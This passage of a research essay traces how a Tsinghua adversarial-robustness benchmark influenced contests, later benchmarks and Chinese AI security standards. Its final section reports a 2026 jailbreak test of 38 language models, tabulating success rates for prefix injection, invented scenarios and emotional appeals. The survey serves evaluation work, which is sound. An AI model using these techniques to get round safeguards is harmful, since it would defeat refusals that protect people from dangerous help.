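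The second-placed team, UM-SIAT, dealt with the scaling problem that AutoAttack's DLR loss was designed to solve. Before computing cross-entropy, it divided all the class scores by the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong-class score. Its program also checked whether targeted attacks sharply lowered a model's accuracy and, if they did, spent the remaining steps on nine target classes in turn.

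*CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, a blog post by the participant c0ldstudy, describes a less successful entry. The team began with C&W and scored 41.76, then switched to PGD with ODI and parts of APGD, which raised its score to 47.11 and placed it 38th among 1,681 teams. The writer thought most of the leading entries differed mainly in their settings and tricks, which fits the narrow range of scores at the top.

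### What the contest showed about published robustness

The organisers published only averages over 15 models, which can hide large differences between defenses. Liu and colleagues, the winners, later gave results for individual models. On seven defenses from the contest's first stage, PGD with ODI lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points more than plain PGD did, although some of the networks differed in size from those in the contest. On an eighth, feature scattering, the difference was almost 12 points. Much of BorderLine's 5.6-point gain therefore probably came from a few fragile models.

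Feature scattering's published accuracy under attack was 60.6%. AutoAttack had already lowered this to 36.6%, and the contest winners' method, A³, lowered it only slightly more, to 36.3%. The contest therefore mainly produced faster tests and did little to correct the published figures further. On TRADES, A³ needs about 178 gradient computations per image, more than the contest allowed, so the winning entry must have been a shorter version of the published method.

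After the contest, the organisers set up an online benchmark under the name ares-bench, which they used again for the 2023 study. Users could upload attacks and defenses, and the site ran the contest's five best attacks alongside 100-step PGD, MIM and C&W.

### Judging attacks without a perturbation budget

In the second contest, attackers could change an image as much as they liked, as long as people still saw the same object. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams. In the first two stages, competitors altered 5,000 images on their own computers and uploaded them, so these stages tested whether attacks transferred to models the competitors could not inspect.

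A program computed the early scores by multiplying the attack success rate by two measures of image quality. One compared the altered images as a group with the originals, and the other estimated how different each altered image would look to a person.

In the final, five human annotators voted on whether each successful attack had changed the image's meaning, and an image got no points if the majority said it had. Five annotators also rated the image's quality on a five-level scale, and the average determined how much of one point it earned. The winning team, AdvRandom, scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000 points.

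Image quality mattered a great deal. The runner-up, GoodAdv, had the lowest attack success rate of the top five teams in both earlier stages, but its images looked good. Its members included Xiao Yang, a co-author of the 2020 benchmark. The rules set no perturbation budget, but AdvRandom tried ℓ∞ budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 for each image and kept the smallest one that fooled a separate group of models. Robustness curves are also based on the smallest successful budget for each image.

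Human votes measure whether something is still "the same object" better than a norm does. But they are expensive to collect, and scores for a later attack judged by different people would be hard to compare with these.

### Face recognition

The Tsinghua group had already applied its curves of attack success against perturbation budget to face recognition in 2020. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 15 ordinary models, nine defended ones and two commercial services. They credit the 2020 benchmark for the curves, and they found each image's smallest successful budget with a line search followed by a binary search.

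They studied face verification, in which a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The model turns each photograph into a list of numbers and computes

D(x₁, x₂) = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

If D is below a threshold, the model classifies the two photographs as the same person. A dodging attack alters one photograph to push D above the threshold, so that the model fails to recognise someone. An impersonation attack pushes D below the threshold for photographs of two different people.

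The attacks in ARES need class scores, which these models don't produce, so Yang and colleagues wrote a separate library. It includes white-box and transfer-based attacks, but no score-based or decision-based ones.

To dodge the ordinary models, BIM needed a median ℓ∞ change of 1.1 to 1.8 colour steps out of 255, depending on the model, compared with more than ten for PGD-AT and TRADES. Adversarial training also raised the error rate on unaltered pairs to about 9%, while 13 of the 15 ordinary models had error rates below 1%. The higher error rate would be a serious drawback for a payment or border-control system.

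The results for JPEG compression show why it helps to run several attacks. Under the ℓ2 norm, BIM needed a median change of 1.36 steps per value to get past JPEG compression, well above the 0.58 to 0.91 it needed for undefended models. C&W needed only 0.75, within its range for undefended models, so JPEG's apparent benefit against BIM came mostly from that attack's weakness.

Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder than dodging, but their white-box results mostly contradict this. On 14 of the 15 ordinary models, BIM needed a smaller median ℓ∞ change for impersonation than for dodging. Their transfer results on Microsoft's service support the conclusion, as 76.7% of dodging attacks succeeded, compared with 65.0% of impersonation attacks. Tencent's service was more resistant, but the researchers still didn't consider it reliable.

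For these transfer attacks, Yang and colleagues developed a method that covers small squares around the eyes, nose and other landmarks while it computes each gradient. Face models differ in which parts of a face they rely on most, so an attack that concentrates on the region that matters most to one model may not fool another. Hiding some of the prominent regions at each step makes the attack use the rest of the face as well.

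### Driving and multimodal models

Two later benchmarks from the group also measured robustness but left out much of the 2020 method. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested systems that locate cars and other objects for self-driving vehicles. They designed 27 kinds of damage to data from cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The damage comes from causes such as weather and faulty sensors, not from an attacker.

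Dong and colleagues explain in a supplement that each kind of damage has five levels of severity, which play a similar role to perturbation budgets. The snowfall rate at the highest level, for example, is about 36 times that at the lowest. They found that motion-related damage caused the largest drop in performance. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, while those that combined cameras with LiDAR did better. The researchers released the code separately from ARES.

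Other researchers have used the data. *RoboFusion* (2024) tests a new detector on two of the benchmark's three damaged datasets, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) created a broader benchmark, *MultiTrust*, for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary text. They tested 21 models on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Only three of the tasks involve adversarial examples, two with altered images and one with altered text.

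For the image tasks, the researchers made adversarial examples on substitute models and asked each target model to caption them. Most models were over 90% accurate on unaltered pictures of simple objects, but untargeted attacks lowered their accuracy to below 20%. Under targeted attacks, more than half the models named the attacker's chosen object over 50% of the time. Each task used 100 images, so a measured accuracy of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points.

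Two open models, CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, resisted the adversarial examples much better. Both have unusually large image encoders, and Zhang and colleagues think the encoders' size stopped the examples from transferring. They also warn that the advantage can disappear if the attacker adds the same encoders to the substitute models. In the 2020 benchmark, a poorly matched substitute had also made the undefended CIFAR-10 model look more robust than it was.

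Zhang and colleagues wrote their own software and report single success rates. They could have plotted a curve by making the images at several budgets and sending each set to all 21 models, but each extra budget would have meant more queries to commercial services. With 32 tasks to run, they may have preferred breadth. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduces MultiTrust-X, which has the same five aspects and again counts both natural and adversarial changes under robustness.

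### RobustART and network design

A group led from Beihang University, with researchers from SenseTime, JD and several British and American universities, studied how much robustness depends on a network's design, a question the 2020 benchmark had left open. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) compared 49 designs by human researchers and over 1,200 produced by automatic search. The group trained the 49 with the same techniques, which removes much of the uncertainty in ARES-Bench's comparison of ResNets and Transformers.

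RobustART has nine attacks, including AutoAttack and a transfer-based attack. Tang and colleagues ran each at three budgets, which for ℓ∞ were 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Three budgets give only a coarse curve, but they cover the range used in most practical comparisons. Tang and colleagues also computed a worst-case score over several attacks, which readers of the 2020 benchmark had to do themselves.

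The best design depended on the test. ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, was the most accurate on clean images but was not among the top five under AutoAttack, where the Transformer ViTAE-S came first. EfficientNet-B4 was the most robust to small differences in how software decodes and resizes images.

### How much of this is reuse?

| Project | Levels of change | Attackers | Software | Authors in common with the 2020 benchmark |
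|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box contest | One budget per dataset | White-box | ARES | Yes, the organisers |
| RobFR | Full curves | White-box, transfer-based | Its own | Yes |
| RobustART | Three budgets | White-box, transfer-based | Its own | No |
| 3D detection | Five severities | None | Its own | Yes |
| MultiTrust | Single success rates | Transfer-based, altered text | Its own | Yes |

Teams from many universities wrote working attacks for ARES in the contest, which is strong evidence that outsiders could use it. The contest is weaker evidence that they preferred it, because the rules required it. The second contest and the later benchmarks show that the organisers' interests spread well beyond image classification, but these projects did not use ARES.

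RobFR is the clearest case of another benchmark adopting the curves, and four of its six authors had also worked on the 2020 paper. RobustART is more independent, but it mentions the Tsinghua benchmark, under its old name RealSafe, only as related work. RobustART's use of several perturbation budgets could as easily have come from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

Other researchers have used the group's datasets more widely than its code. These include both the damaged driving data and the 1,000 ImageNet photographs from ARES-Bench. A fixed set of images is easy to reuse because it does not depend on old versions of Python or PyTorch, and it lets researchers compare new results directly with published ones.

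## Do Chinese standards and industrial tests follow its methods?

Members of the Tsinghua group helped write an industry framework on AI security and, very probably, a draft national standard. No public evidence shows that the group's robustness curves became part of an official test. The best evidence of influence would be a standard that cites the 2020 benchmark or requires ARES. Shared authorship is weaker evidence, because people who help write a standard don't always add their own methods to it. Similar content is the weakest evidence, because Chinese engineers read the same foreign papers on adversarial examples as the Tsinghua group did.

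A standard that required attacks at several perturbation budgets might not have taken the idea from Tsinghua, because Carlini and colleagues had recommended this in 2019. Tsinghua's influence would be clearer if the standard used a detail specific to the benchmark, such as the list of 15 attacks or the ImageNet budget of √0.001 on a rescaled ℓ2 norm.

### The 2020 industry framework

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, published an AI security framework, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, in December 2020. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2020) worked on it with RealAI, Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360 and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The framework advises companies on protecting their algorithms, data, software platforms and business operations. It arranges this work in five levels, from secure design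 to legal action against attackers.

Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of robustness test. In a test of natural robustness, a company changes the input in ways that could happen by accident. Baidu's service, for example, adds noise, blur, fog or frost to images and shifts their position or brightness. In a test of adversarial robustness, the company uses adversarial examples to imitate an attacker. Wei and colleagues name five tools for this: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox, Baidu's Advbox and RealAI's RealSafe.

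They set no perturbation budget or query limit, and they don't specify what the attacker knows or how to report the results. A company could run FGSM once at a tiny budget and still have done the test they describe. The 2020 benchmark specified all four.

None of the framework's 34 footnotes refers to the 2020 benchmark. Its table of Chinese achievements does credit the Tsinghua group for other work, including the victory of Jun Zhu's team over more than 100 others in a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks and defenses.

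This omission is striking because two of the benchmark's authors, Yinpeng Dong and RealAI's Zihao Xiao, were among the framework's 27 writers. Dong's name appears in the same Chinese characters in the framework and on his doctoral thesis, *深度学习的对抗攻击与鲁棒性测评* (2021). Tsinghua was not one of the organisations behind the framework, so Dong probably took part through RealAI.

The advice on defenses is also hard to reconcile with the benchmark. The table pairs each of four recommendations from the framework with the closest CIFAR-10 model that Dong and colleagues tested. The accuracies are those under untargeted white-box BIM attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

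| Recommended defense | Closest model in the benchmark | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | PGD-AT | 48.3% |
| Random noise or random model parameters | RSE | 23.5% |
| Compressing or cleaning the image to destroy the perturbation | JPEG | 3.2% |
| Training that moves class boundaries further from the images | DeepDefense | 0.0% |

Wei and colleagues write that the last of these methods made models more robust, citing the paper that introduced DeepDefense. In the benchmark, DeepDefense did no better against BIM than the undefended model. The comparison was a little unfair, since DeepDefense used a very simple network and was intended for ℓ2 attacks, but anyone working from the benchmark would still have added a warning.

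The framework also has an error about adversarial training. Wei and colleagues write that Mądry and colleagues trained on a mixture of adversarial and real images, but Mądry's team used only the adversarial ones. Carlini had criticised DEEPSEC for using such a mixture.

The two documents share foreign sources where they agree. Both favour adversarial training, for which Wei and colleagues cite Mądry and colleagues directly. Both also see some value in randomness, for which the framework relies on two papers from American universities. Neither agreement is evidence that the writers used the Tsinghua results.

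### RealAI and the two RealSafes

The group's methods could most plausibly have reached industry through RealAI. Xiao worked there in 2020, and the 2023 ARES-Bench study listed RealAI affiliations. The company's testing product is called RealSafe, which was also the first name of ARES, the group's free library.

RealAI's product and the free library share the name RealSafe, which makes it easy to overestimate the group's influence. Wei and colleagues list CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Advbox as open-source tools for academic research, but not the free library. They list RealSafe separately, as a commercial platform for testing computer-vision models, so they must mean RealAI's product.

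RealSafe also had a different purpose, since it came with a software kit that customers could install to clean up suspicious inputs before their model processed them. The kit resembles the JPEG defense, which failed against white-box attackers in the benchmark. The kit may be more useful to a company that offers its model through a web service, where outsiders can only send queries, because Dong and colleagues found that input transformations sometimes help a lot against query-based attacks. Nothing in the framework indicates whether RealSafe could plot robustness curves or shared any code with ARES.

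RealAI's role in the framework also went beyond adversarial examples. Wei and colleagues describe its software for training models on private data held by several companies, and its service for detecting faked faces and voices, which they mention alongside Baidu's. The company could have joined the project for any of these reasons.

Other companies had their own tools. Baidu's self-driving system, Apollo, used AdvBox, which combined model hardening, detection of adversarial examples and formal verification of robustness. Baidu's security team showed in 2018 that a specially made picture on the back of a car could hide the car from a self-driving system. At a hacking contest in 2020, a competitor used a cheap device to jam a car's radar, and the car drove into an obstacle. A limit on pixel changes is a poor description of the picture attack and doesn't apply to radar jamming, so a carmaker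 that adopted the full Tsinghua benchmark would still need other tests.

Industry could have used the benchmark more directly to set query limits. The Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime capped how often customers could call their services per day and per second. Wei and colleagues recommend such caps against attackers who try to copy a model or learn whether a particular record was in its training data. The benchmark's curves of accuracy against number of queries could help a company choose a cap that also slows adversarial attacks, but the framework doesn't mention this use.

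### The national standard

China's national committee for information-security standards was already working on a standard for assessing machine-learning algorithms when CAICT published its framework. Shangguan, Hu and colleagues completed a draft for comment, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*, in July 2021. The public consultation ran from 4 August to 2 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*.

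The draft has the strongest personal links to the benchmark of any official document. It lists 18 drafting organisations, with Tsinghua second and RealAI third. The others include CAICT, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Among the 30 individual drafters are a Su Hang and a Dong Yinpeng. The draft doesn't give their affiliations, but because Tsinghua is on the list, they are almost certainly the researchers of those names who co-wrote the benchmark.

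Four of the drafters, including Dong, have the same names as writers of the CAICT framework, so a fairly small circle seems to have worked on both documents. That gave the Tsinghua group a chance to promote its methods, but two people out of 30 can't have decided the content alone.

The final version is very probably GB/T 42888-2023, because its Chinese title is identical to the one that Wei and colleagues gave in 2020 for the standard in preparation. In English it is called *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*. China's market regulator, SAMR, and its standards administration, SAC, issued it on 6 August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies are not generally obliged to follow, although regulators can also use it as a reference for their own assessments.

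GB/T 42888 covers far more than image classifiers. It sets out requirements and assessment methods for algorithmic technology and the services that use it, from an algorithm's design to its retirement. Two annexes deal with what the standard calls algorithmic recommendation services, which include systems that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or make scheduling decisions.

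An ℓ∞ budget has no obvious meaning for most of these services. A news recommender, for example, works from a reader's past clicks, and a click can't be changed by 8/255. Any test with adversarial images would fit better in the chapter on algorithmic technology. The standard's scope and chapter headings mention neither adversarial examples nor perturbation budgets, but they are too general to show what the detailed tests require.

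The standard has no normative references, so compliance doesn't require following any other document, including the 2020 paper and the ISO/IEC 24029 series, the international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 of that series covers formal methods, which aim to prove that a model is robust, whereas the Tsinghua benchmark is used to find attacks that succeed. The Chinese drafters could still have copied ideas from either source. So far, the evidence for Tsinghua's influence on GB/T 42888 is limited to shared people on the 2021 draft. There is no known citation of the benchmark or use of ARES.

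In 2020 the China Communications Standards Association was drafting a standard closer to the group's work, with requirements and test methods for the adversarial robustness of face-recognition systems. The Tsinghua group released RobFR, a face-recognition benchmark with full robustness curves, the same year. No known evidence connects the two projects beyond their timing and subject, and Wei and colleagues mention only the standard's title. The case for a link would be much stronger if the standard required separate curves for dodging and impersonation attacks, as in RobFR.

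The links are weaker still for other standards work:

- The national committee's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023), a white paper on AI security standards, lists both Tsinghua and Alibaba among its writers. Tsinghua is a large university, so its name alone doesn't show that Zhu's group took part.
- The People's Bank of China's *人工智能算法金融应用评价规范* (2021) is a standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance. It has no known link to the benchmark.
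- The Sichuan cyberspace security association's *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025) covers the security of AI algorithms in general, and it took effect in December 2025. It has no known link to the benchmark either.

### The benchmark with Alibaba

The only clear case of an industrial partner using ARES is the 2021 white-box contest that Dong and colleagues organised with Alibaba's security group. Because the contest used ARES directly, it is better evidence than any of the standards.

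The contest is only partial evidence that industry adopted the method. It left out the robustness curves, and no company had to pass the test before selling a product.

### Tests of language models in 2026

Recent Chinese tests have moved towards language models and text-based attacks. Shen (2026), in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*, describes one test that the data company Dongbi and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published in July 2026. They put 313 high-risk questions about science and technology to 38 Chinese and foreign models. An attack counted as successful if it got a model to help with a request it should have refused.

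| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 7.6% |
| Emotional appeal, with examples | 26.5% |
| Emotional appeal | 30.7% |
| Prefix injection (dictating how the answer begins) | 43.4% |
| Invented scenario | 51.3% |
| Invented scenario, with examples | 53.8% |

Shen mentions no perturbation budgets, and these attacks would be difficult to plot on a robustness curve because wordings can't be ordered from small to large as image budgets can. Adding examples made the invented scenario slightly more effective but made the emotional appeal less effective. The other kind of curve from 2020, which plots success against the number of queries, would be easier to adapt because testers could count the attempts each attack needs.

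The test's developers do share the Tsinghua group's dislike of relying on one number. They recommend replacing the refusal rate with a set of measures that also covers how reliable and how dangerous the answers are. Of the questions that models answered, 55.1% received answers that were both reliable and open to serious misuse. Using several measures is a sensible idea that many people could have had independently, and Shen doesn't connect it with the 2020 benchmark.

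In May 2026 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released FlagSafe, a security platform for large models that combines simulated attacks, defenses and methods for looking inside a model. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) names Peking University, Beihang University and several other partners, but not Tsinghua or RealAI, though either could be among the "other domestic institutions" at the end of the list.

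RealAI has changed direction too. *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a Beijing Youth Daily article about the company, reports that its team has built a model to probe the leading large language models for weaknesses. The problems it mentions include made-up answers, bias, leaked data and malicious instructions. RealAI still tests systems by attacking them, but most of these problems are not well described as small changes to pixel values.

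All three projects are unofficial, so they don't show what China's official standards for generative AI require. Perturbation budgets still matter for models that accept images, such as those in the Tsinghua group's MultiTrust benchmark.
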